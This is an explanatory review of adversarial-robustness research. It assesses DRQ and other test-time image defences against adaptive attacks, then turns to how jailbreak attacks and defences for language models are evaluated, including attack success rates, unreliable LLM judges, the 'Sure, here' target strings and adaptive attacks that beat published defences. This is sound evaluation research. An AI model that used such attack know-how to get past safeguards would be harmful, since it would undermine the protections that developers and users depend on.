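The table shows the accuracy on CIFAR10, in per cent, without and with DRQ. The models of Wong, Gowal and Rice are adversarially trained, while the Hendrycks model is trained on heavily altered images. DRQ measures distance in the ℓ∞ norm for Wong and Gowal and in the ℓ2 norm for the other two. The rotations are random, by up to 20 degrees, and the translations are by up to four pixels. The corruptions come from CIFAR10-C, a version of the test set with noise, blur, weather effects and similar changes, used here at the highest severity. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in an ensemble.

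| Model | Clean images | Rotations | Translations | Corruptions | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 83.34 → 82.44 | 43.74 → 61.31 | 59.08 → 61.23 | 66.41 → 68.44 | 43.37 → 48.52 |
| Gowal and colleagues | 89.48 → 89.22 | 51.93 → 64.56 | 78.16 → 78.46 | 72.58 → 73.12 | 61.51 → 64.41 |
| Rice and colleagues | 88.67 → 88.84 | 43.49 → 56.20 | 63.96 → 65.55 | 71.96 → 73.20 | 66.77 → 72.65 |
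| Hendrycks and colleagues | 95.08 → 95.28 | 74.93 → 87.66 | 92.08 → 92.61 | 81.33 → 81.88 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

Gains were by far the largest on rotations, at 12 to 18 points, and Schwinn and his co-authors do not explain why. Gains on corruptions were at most two points. They were also small on two harder ImageNet variants. The Wong model improved from 1.6% to 2.1% on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and from 31.4% to 33.3% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions.

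Using the ℓ∞ norm on the Rice model, which was trained in the ℓ2 norm, lowered its accuracy on corrupted images from 71.96% to 70.08%. Using the training norm, or ℓ2 for models without adversarial training, avoided such losses on all the corruption benchmarks.

The preprint's text gives the largest worst-case gain as 5.15 points, for the Wong model, but its results table shows two larger gains. A CIFAR100 model gains 5.18 points, and the Rice model gains 8.39, reaching 75.16% when DRQ uses the ℓ∞ norm.

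Schwinn and his co-authors tested whether DRQ needs its internal attacks by replacing exploration, quantification or both with random noise. Every such version was 0.1 to 0.75 points less accurate than the plain classifier, so DRQ depends on finding the extreme points in the neighbourhood rather than sampling it at random. A stronger attack inside the method helped a little. When the exploration step used one of the team's adaptive attacks, the Wong model's worst-case accuracy rose from 48.52% to 49.56%.

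DRQ fails in two important cases. On the Hendrycks model, it retained 84.49% accuracy against FAB, one of the attacks in the ensemble, but an adaptive attack reduced that to zero. On networks with neither adversarial training nor special data augmentation, DRQ did not considerably change robustness on any dataset. The search radius from the calibration step was orders of magnitude smaller for these networks, and Schwinn and his coauthors suspect that a network needs some robustness before DRQ can have an effect. The abstract's claim that DRQ improves "any differentiable pre-trained model" is therefore too broad, because DRQ runs on any such model but improves only some of them.

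### How strong were the attacks?

An attacker who knows about DRQ needs an adversarial example in a robust region of the wrong class, because DRQ will change the prediction if the region is fragile. Schwinn and colleagues designed two adaptive attacks to find such examples, both based on PGD with 100 steps. At every step, the noise attack averages the gradient over ten randomly shifted copies of the image. The nested attack averages it over four copies, each shifted by its own short PGD attack. Both attacks use the gradients of the underlying classifier, not of DRQ as a whole.

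The table gives the Wong model's accuracy under the main attacks, with DRQ in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Attack | Without DRQ | With DRQ |
|---|---|---|
| FAB | 44.35 | 71.43 |
| Square (no gradients, random search) | 51.22 | 72.28 |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 47.05 | 62.27 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 45.83 | 58.97 |
| Noise attack | 46.77 | 52.62 |
| Nested attack | 53.59 | 53.73 |
| All attacks together | 43.37 | 48.52 |

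DRQ seems to add 13 to 27 points against standard attacks. It adds about six against the noise attack and almost nothing against the nested attack. The paper deserves credit for reporting the combined figure, since the standard attacks alone would have made DRQ look far better.

Even so, 48.52% is probably too high. Without DRQ, all the attacks together lower accuracy by only one point more than the best single attack. With DRQ, the difference is four points, so the attacks are succeeding on different images and none of them is close to finding every weakness. A better attack could plausibly erase the remaining five-point gain.

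The natural candidate is an end-to-end attack, which computes gradients through the entire DRQ procedure. Schwinn and his colleagues tried one, replacing the sign function in DRQ's internal attacks to make the whole procedure differentiable. For the same number of iterations, its success rate was only 0.11 points higher than that of their adaptive attack, and it required much more computation. They found that its gradients vanished or exploded when backpropagated through so many steps. This is a form of gradient obfuscation, so the weak result is little evidence of DRQ's robustness. Running Square on the whole procedure was no more effective.

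Other checks were more reassuring. The accuracy fell to zero when the budget grew to 32/255, as it should, and attacks with four times as many iterations lowered it only from 48.52% to 47.93%. But more iterations of an attack that ignores most of the defence are no substitute for an attack designed around it. The paper reports no attack that runs DRQ in the forward pass and uses a simpler approximation for its gradient in the backward pass, which is the usual remedy when gradients vanish. It also reports no attack that was developed against a version of DRQ with fewer internal steps and then transferred to the full one.

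### Evaluations of other test-time defences

Both of these techniques appear in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022), from the same conference. The paper reports attacks on nine defences that run an optimisation for each test image. All nine were weaker than originally reported. Five were built on adversarially trained models, and none of those five improved on the underlying model. DRQ was not among the nine, nor among the 14 further defences listed in the appendix, so this evaluation neither confirms nor refutes its results.

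One of the nine, a defence by Wu and colleagues, resembles DRQ. It also runs a 20-step PGD attack on the test image, in the hope that a wrong prediction will change more easily than a correct one. When Croce and colleagues transferred attacks from the undefended models, the defence seemed to add 2.9 to 9.1 points of robust accuracy. They then attacked a five-step version of the defence with approximate gradients and transferred those images to the full version. The worst result over both attacks was between 2.0 points below and 0.2 points above the undefended models. DRQ's gains of roughly three to eight points are in the same range as the gains Wu's defence first seemed to offer. They have survived attacks designed to find sturdy examples, a harder test than plain transfer, but have not been shown to survive the kind of attack that removed the gains of Wu's defence.

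Croce and colleagues also object that such defences are slow, having multiplied the time per prediction by between 2 and 518. They argue that any gain in robustness should be weighed against the extra computation. By that standard, DRQ's 400 passes are a lot of computation for a gain of five points against attacks, although they may be easier to justify for a gain of 17 points on rotated images.

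Later research has concentrated on purification with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned whether attacks developed for adversarially trained models are the strongest against such defences. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that adversarial examples made against one purifier also fool others with quite different designs.

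Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) made the largest correction in *TARO*. They re-examined CLIPure, a defence that optimises its input at test time, and its robust accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from a reported 91.1% to zero. The original attack treated the gradients inside the defence as constants, as PyTorch does by default, so it could not account for how the defence would react to a change in the image. The exploding gradients that Schwinn's group describes suggest that their end-to-end attack did not treat these gradients as constants.

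Wesego and Rooshenas do not dismiss test-time defences, and they propose one of their own. On a sample of 128 images, it retained 87.5% accuracy under an attack through the full procedure when combined with a model trained to recognise adversarial changes, and 71.1% without that model. On natural shifts, their method raised average accuracy across five types of CIFAR10 corruption from 76.3% to 89.1%. This gain is far larger than DRQ's, but they used a different classifier and a pretrained diffusion model, and they did not test DRQ.

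Later work has also used an attack as a correction. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) does this for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The defence changes each test image by up to 4/255 to move CLIP's internal representation of it as far as possible from the original. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) compares this and similar defences using adversarial examples computed against undefended CLIP, assuming the attacker does not know about the defence. That is a weaker test than the ones Schwinn and colleagues ran in 2022.

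No independent attack on DRQ seems to have appeared. Retesting old defences is laborious. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) selected 211 defence papers with public code but could reproduce only 46, mostly because the rest relied on outdated software or lacked documentation.

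## From image classifiers to the evaluation of language models

The main doubt about GGA and DRQ is whether their inventors tested them against strong enough attacks. Schwinn's later papers raise the same doubt about large language models (LLMs), which developers train to refuse harmful requests and attackers try to make comply. In the workshop paper *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) warned that research on these models could repeat the faulty defence evaluations of computer vision. They blamed those evaluations partly on the slow adoption of best practices, and wanted rules for language models in place before many defences appeared.

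Their first rule is to state the full threat model, including what the attacker may change, how much of it, and what counts as success. They advise keeping the limits on the attacker loose, because a defence built for a narrow threat model tends to break once somebody relaxes it. For benchmarks, however, they recommend simple, narrow test sets that everyone shares. They concede that researchers may overfit to these sets, and suggest measuring this by comparing results on old and new benchmarks, as image researchers did with a second ImageNet test set.

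As an example, Schwinn's group examined a new defence with a certified guarantee of robustness. The guarantee depended on an assumption about what every attack must contain. Without access to the defence's code, the group dropped the assumption and got past the defence with less than a day's work, though they do not call this a complete evaluation. They also showed that embedding-space attacks, which need full access to a model, are a serious threat to open models.

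This paper contains the clearest documented link to the image work. Schwinn and colleagues write that many established best practices still apply to language models, citing the Jitter paper and three papers by other groups. They do not specify which practice they took from the Jitter paper. They add that some practices do not transfer directly, because text is made of discrete units while pixel values can change gradually. They also cite Schwinn's dissertation, and the DRQ paper as an example of research on robustness.

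### What image research had in its favour

Schwinn and colleagues' February 2025 position paper, which also criticises early detectors, bases its argument on the comparison with computer vision. They argue that computer-vision researchers pursued good scores and neglected rigorous, standardised evaluation, so most defences looked effective until somebody else tested them, and that language-model research risks the same outcome under worse conditions.

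| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | The predicted label is wrong | The answer is harmful, by a vague standard |
| Limit on the attacker | A fixed budget, such as 8/255 per pixel value | No agreed limit |
| Automatic attacks | Strong, with full access to the model | Weak |
| Models tested | Public models on shared leaderboards | Often proprietary models that change over time |

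Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, reached a similar diagnosis independently of Schwinn's group. They also explain why language models have no equivalent of the pixel budget. In image classification, the budget keeps an attacker from changing the correct label, since replacing a cat with a dog does not fool the classifier. A harmful answer is harmful whatever the request looked like, so the attacker does not have to stay close to any original input. They add that people still find better attacks than automatic methods do, so a defender cannot test a model simply by running a standard program, as image researchers do with AutoAttack.

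The remedies in the 2025 position paper are narrow tasks with measurable outcomes, open models that other researchers can retest, and shared benchmarks. Schwinn and colleagues discuss several objections. The most serious is that simple tasks may stop reflecting real threats, and a field could spend years improving a score that has little to do with what attackers do. The pixel budget has the same weakness, since real attackers don't have to respect it. But a narrow task can still rule out bad defences, because a defence that fails against a restricted attacker will also fail against one with more options.

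A second difficulty is that image research had all these advantages and still produced faulty evaluations. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini describes a defence, published at a leading security conference, whose accuracy fell to 5% after a one-character change to the attack. Carlini finds this worrying because researchers know more about evaluating image classifiers than about anything else in the field. The GGA and DRQ papers had clear labels and fixed budgets too, and the robustness of their methods is still uncertain. Measurable tasks help outsiders find bad evaluations, but they don't ensure that inventors attack their own defences properly.

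The 2025 paper's comparison with vision is explicit, but its reference list includes none of the papers on Jitter, GGA and DRQ.

### How much of a success rate is noise

Schwinn is also a co-author of a paper that puts numbers on the problem. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), begin with sample size. The usual measure of an attack on a language model is its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which it achieves its goal. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. For a rate of 50% measured on n prompts, the margin of error is roughly

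$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}$$

which is eight percentage points for 150 prompts and one point for the 10,000 labelled test images of CIFAR10. Common collections of harmful prompts have between 100 and 500 entries, and some papers use as few as 40. Jitter's median lead over the next-best loss was about half a point. On 150 prompts, a single prompt is worth two thirds of a point, so nobody could have seen a lead of that size. (Half a point is also less than the margin for 10,000 images, but the losses competed on the same images, which makes the difference between them more precise than either figure alone.)

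The samples are this small mainly because attacking language models takes so much computation. One standard automatic attack needs 256,000 forward passes per prompt with its default settings, whereas the main Jitter test used 100 steps per image. Evaluating 150 prompts therefore takes about 38 million passes through a very large network, compared with about a million steps on a small one for the whole CIFAR10 test set.

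Beyer and colleagues applied their statistics to OpenAI researchers' claim that their o1 model refuses more harmful requests than its rivals and wrongly refuses fewer harmless ones. On a public set of 250 harmless prompts, o1 responded correctly to about 232 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 222, according to counts that Beyer's group read off a chart. Their test gives a p-value of 0.12, so the difference could easily be chance. They concede that OpenAI's larger internal datasets support the claim. However, their test treats the two results as independent samples, although both models received the same prompts. A paired test could give a p-value anywhere from about 0.002 to nearly 0.2, depending on how many prompts both models got wrong. Publishing the result for each prompt would settle the question without a larger dataset.

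Implementation details add to the uncertainty. Beyer's group ran one attack on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, in several reasonable set-ups, varying the conversation format, the numerical precision and the filter for invalid inputs. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% when they left out the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The group gives no error margins in the table of these results, although it urges everyone to report them. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so the margin is about eight points. Chance may explain part of the spread, but probably not all of it, since every set-up used the same prompts.

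Beyer and colleagues also argue for small datasets, because they let university groups with little computing power test ideas quickly and are enough when an effect is large. One influential study needed only 50 prompts to show that attacks adapted to each model succeed almost every time. If an attack succeeds on all 50 prompts, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is still 93%. Fifty prompts are therefore enough to show that a defence has failed, but too few to rank two attacks of similar strength.

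They also mention that machine learning has often advanced despite flawed metrics, for example in image generation. That argument is weaker here, because people can see that generated pictures have improved without relying on a metric, but have no similar way to tell whether a defence would withstand an attack that nobody has tried.

### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

A program can evaluate an image classifier by comparing the predicted label with the correct one, but a language model's answer has to be read. Researchers usually leave this to an LLM judge, a second language model that classifies the answer as harmful or harmless. Its verdicts determine the attack's measured success rate. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys evaluate attacks by success rate alone.

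Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on 5.27 million answers from 25 models under 10 attacks. One judge defines harm more strictly, so some gap between them was expected, but its size varied, with biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models. A constant gap would leave rankings intact, but a varying one means that the choice of judge can change which model looks safer. In the o1 comparison, for example, an automatic judge gave o1 a clear lead over Claude on harmful requests (p = 0.004), while human raters put the two at 92% and 90% (p = 0.38).

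Beyer's group had no human labels for the 5.27 million answers, so they could not tell which judge was right. They still defend using judges, arguing that language is ambiguous, no set of rules will cover every case, judges keep improving, and there is no other practical way to assess so many answers.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by Moritz Ladenburger, Tim Beyer, Schwinn and colleagues, adds the human labels. The team sent 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, to four open models, using four attacks and the plain requests as a baseline. People then rated 6,642 of the answers that one judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 or more counts as harmful. The team rated 2,370 answers and hired labellers for the rest. In a check of 90 assignments, the team agreed with the hired labellers on 95%.

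The raters found only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages of harmful and harmless answers, but its counts are clear.) The team then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these answers, half of them harmful. Their average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures), only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Moving the threshold for a harmful verdict did not help much. Combining judges did not help much either, because they often made the same mistakes.

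The title overstates the result a little. The team labelled only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, because labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up the budget. This removed the answers that any judge would get right. StrongREJECT had already misclassified every harmless answer left in the sample, and judges tend to make the same mistakes. Their accuracy on all of a model's answers would surely be much higher. The sample does suit the important question of how far to trust a reported success.

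That question matters most for attacks that make many attempts. Researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of its attempts, and one attack in the study made up to 10,000 per request. With so many attempts, a judge that is occasionally wrong will almost certainly flag a harmless answer as harmful. The team corrected for this by multiplying each success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. In their main example, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the correction.

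They also recommend collecting several flagged answers per request. If each has a probability q of being harmful, and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of N flagged answers is harmful is

$$1 - (1-q)^N$$

With q = 0.22, this is 22% for one answer, 71% for five and 92% for ten. In practice, errors are correlated, because judges err far more often on some requests than on others, so ten flagged answers to one request give less assurance than the formula suggests. The correction also accounts only for answers wrongly flagged as harmful. The team did not label the answers that StrongREJECT had rated safe, so they cannot say how many successful attacks it missed.

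Other studies suggest that judges miss many harmful answers. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that small changes that leave an answer just as harmful can raise the share of harmful answers a judge misses by up to 24 percentage points. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested judges on 596 human-labelled answers from HarmBench. General chat models used as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. HarmBench's own classifier caught 97.4%, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. The same classifier did little better than chance in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Gao used the classifier's own validation set, while Schwinn's group used newer models and included only answers that had been flagged. The gap therefore reflects both unfamiliar material and the selection of difficult cases, and neither study separates the two effects.

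As a partial remedy, *A Coin Flip for Safety* introduces ReliableBench, the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate, with an average accuracy of 70%. The team chose these requests using the same accuracy figures, so some of the improvement is probably due to chance. Subtle harms such as propaganda may also be harder to judge than explicit violence, so a benchmark of easily judged requests could represent real threats poorly. The 2025 position paper raised the same concern about simple tasks.

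### Links that a reader can only infer

Both 2026 papers contrast language models with image classifiers. Beyer and colleagues include an appendix on the history of image robustness, where they cite AutoAttack, RobustBench and Torchattacks but not the Jitter paper. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites Schwinn's earlier papers on language models but none of the three image papers.

Jitter may still have influenced one of Beyer and colleagues' criticisms. Many attacks on language models try to make the model produce a fixed target string from the dataset, usually one beginning with "Sure, here". A model that would phrase its agreement differently is harder to push towards that string, so it looks more robust than it is. Jitter had exposed a similar error, in which a classifier looked robust because the attack maximised an unsuitable loss.

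The two cases are similar, but the remedies differ. Beyer and colleagues credit lasting progress in other fields to consistent losses, where a better loss value guarantees a higher success rate, citing a 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues. The distance at the centre of Jitter is not consistent in that sense. Suppose the first of three classes is correct. Outputs of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 give the right answer but lie 0.80 from the true label, while outputs of 0.49, 0.51 and 0 give a wrong answer and lie only 0.72 from it. The older CW loss is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, but Jitter generally beat it. If Schwinn brought a lesson about losses from the image work, it was probably the general one that a poor objective can make a model look safe.

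The term "distribution shift" is a weaker clue because it is common throughout machine learning. It appears in the title of the DRQ paper, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* attributes the judges' errors to shifts between attacks, models and types of request.

### The promises and forecasts of 2025

In the 2025 position paper, Schwinn and colleagues promised a retrospective after one year. It does not seem to have appeared. Schwinn's publication list at Mila includes the judge study and both position papers, but no retrospective.

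They also predicted that outside re-evaluations of published defences would become rare because each one takes so much effort, but so far this has not happened. Eight months later, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Further tests in 2026 included *Revisiting JBShield*, which examined a single defence, and *AutoDojo*, a benchmark with an attacker that adapts to each defence.

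The reasoning behind the forecast was sounder than the forecast. Nasr's team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It assumed an attacker with ample computing power and ran a competition with more than 500 participants, which few university groups could afford. The team judges that adaptive testing of language-model defences is worse than adaptive testing of image defences was a decade earlier. Automation may reduce the cost. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI research agents devised attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and presents this as a step towards fully automating the testing of defences.

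Nobody seems to have counted what share of new defences is tested by outsiders, so that share may be falling even as the number of tests grows. Coverage is also uneven. In November 2026, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* still described adaptive testing of defences for web agents (models that operate a browser for their users) as limited in scope.
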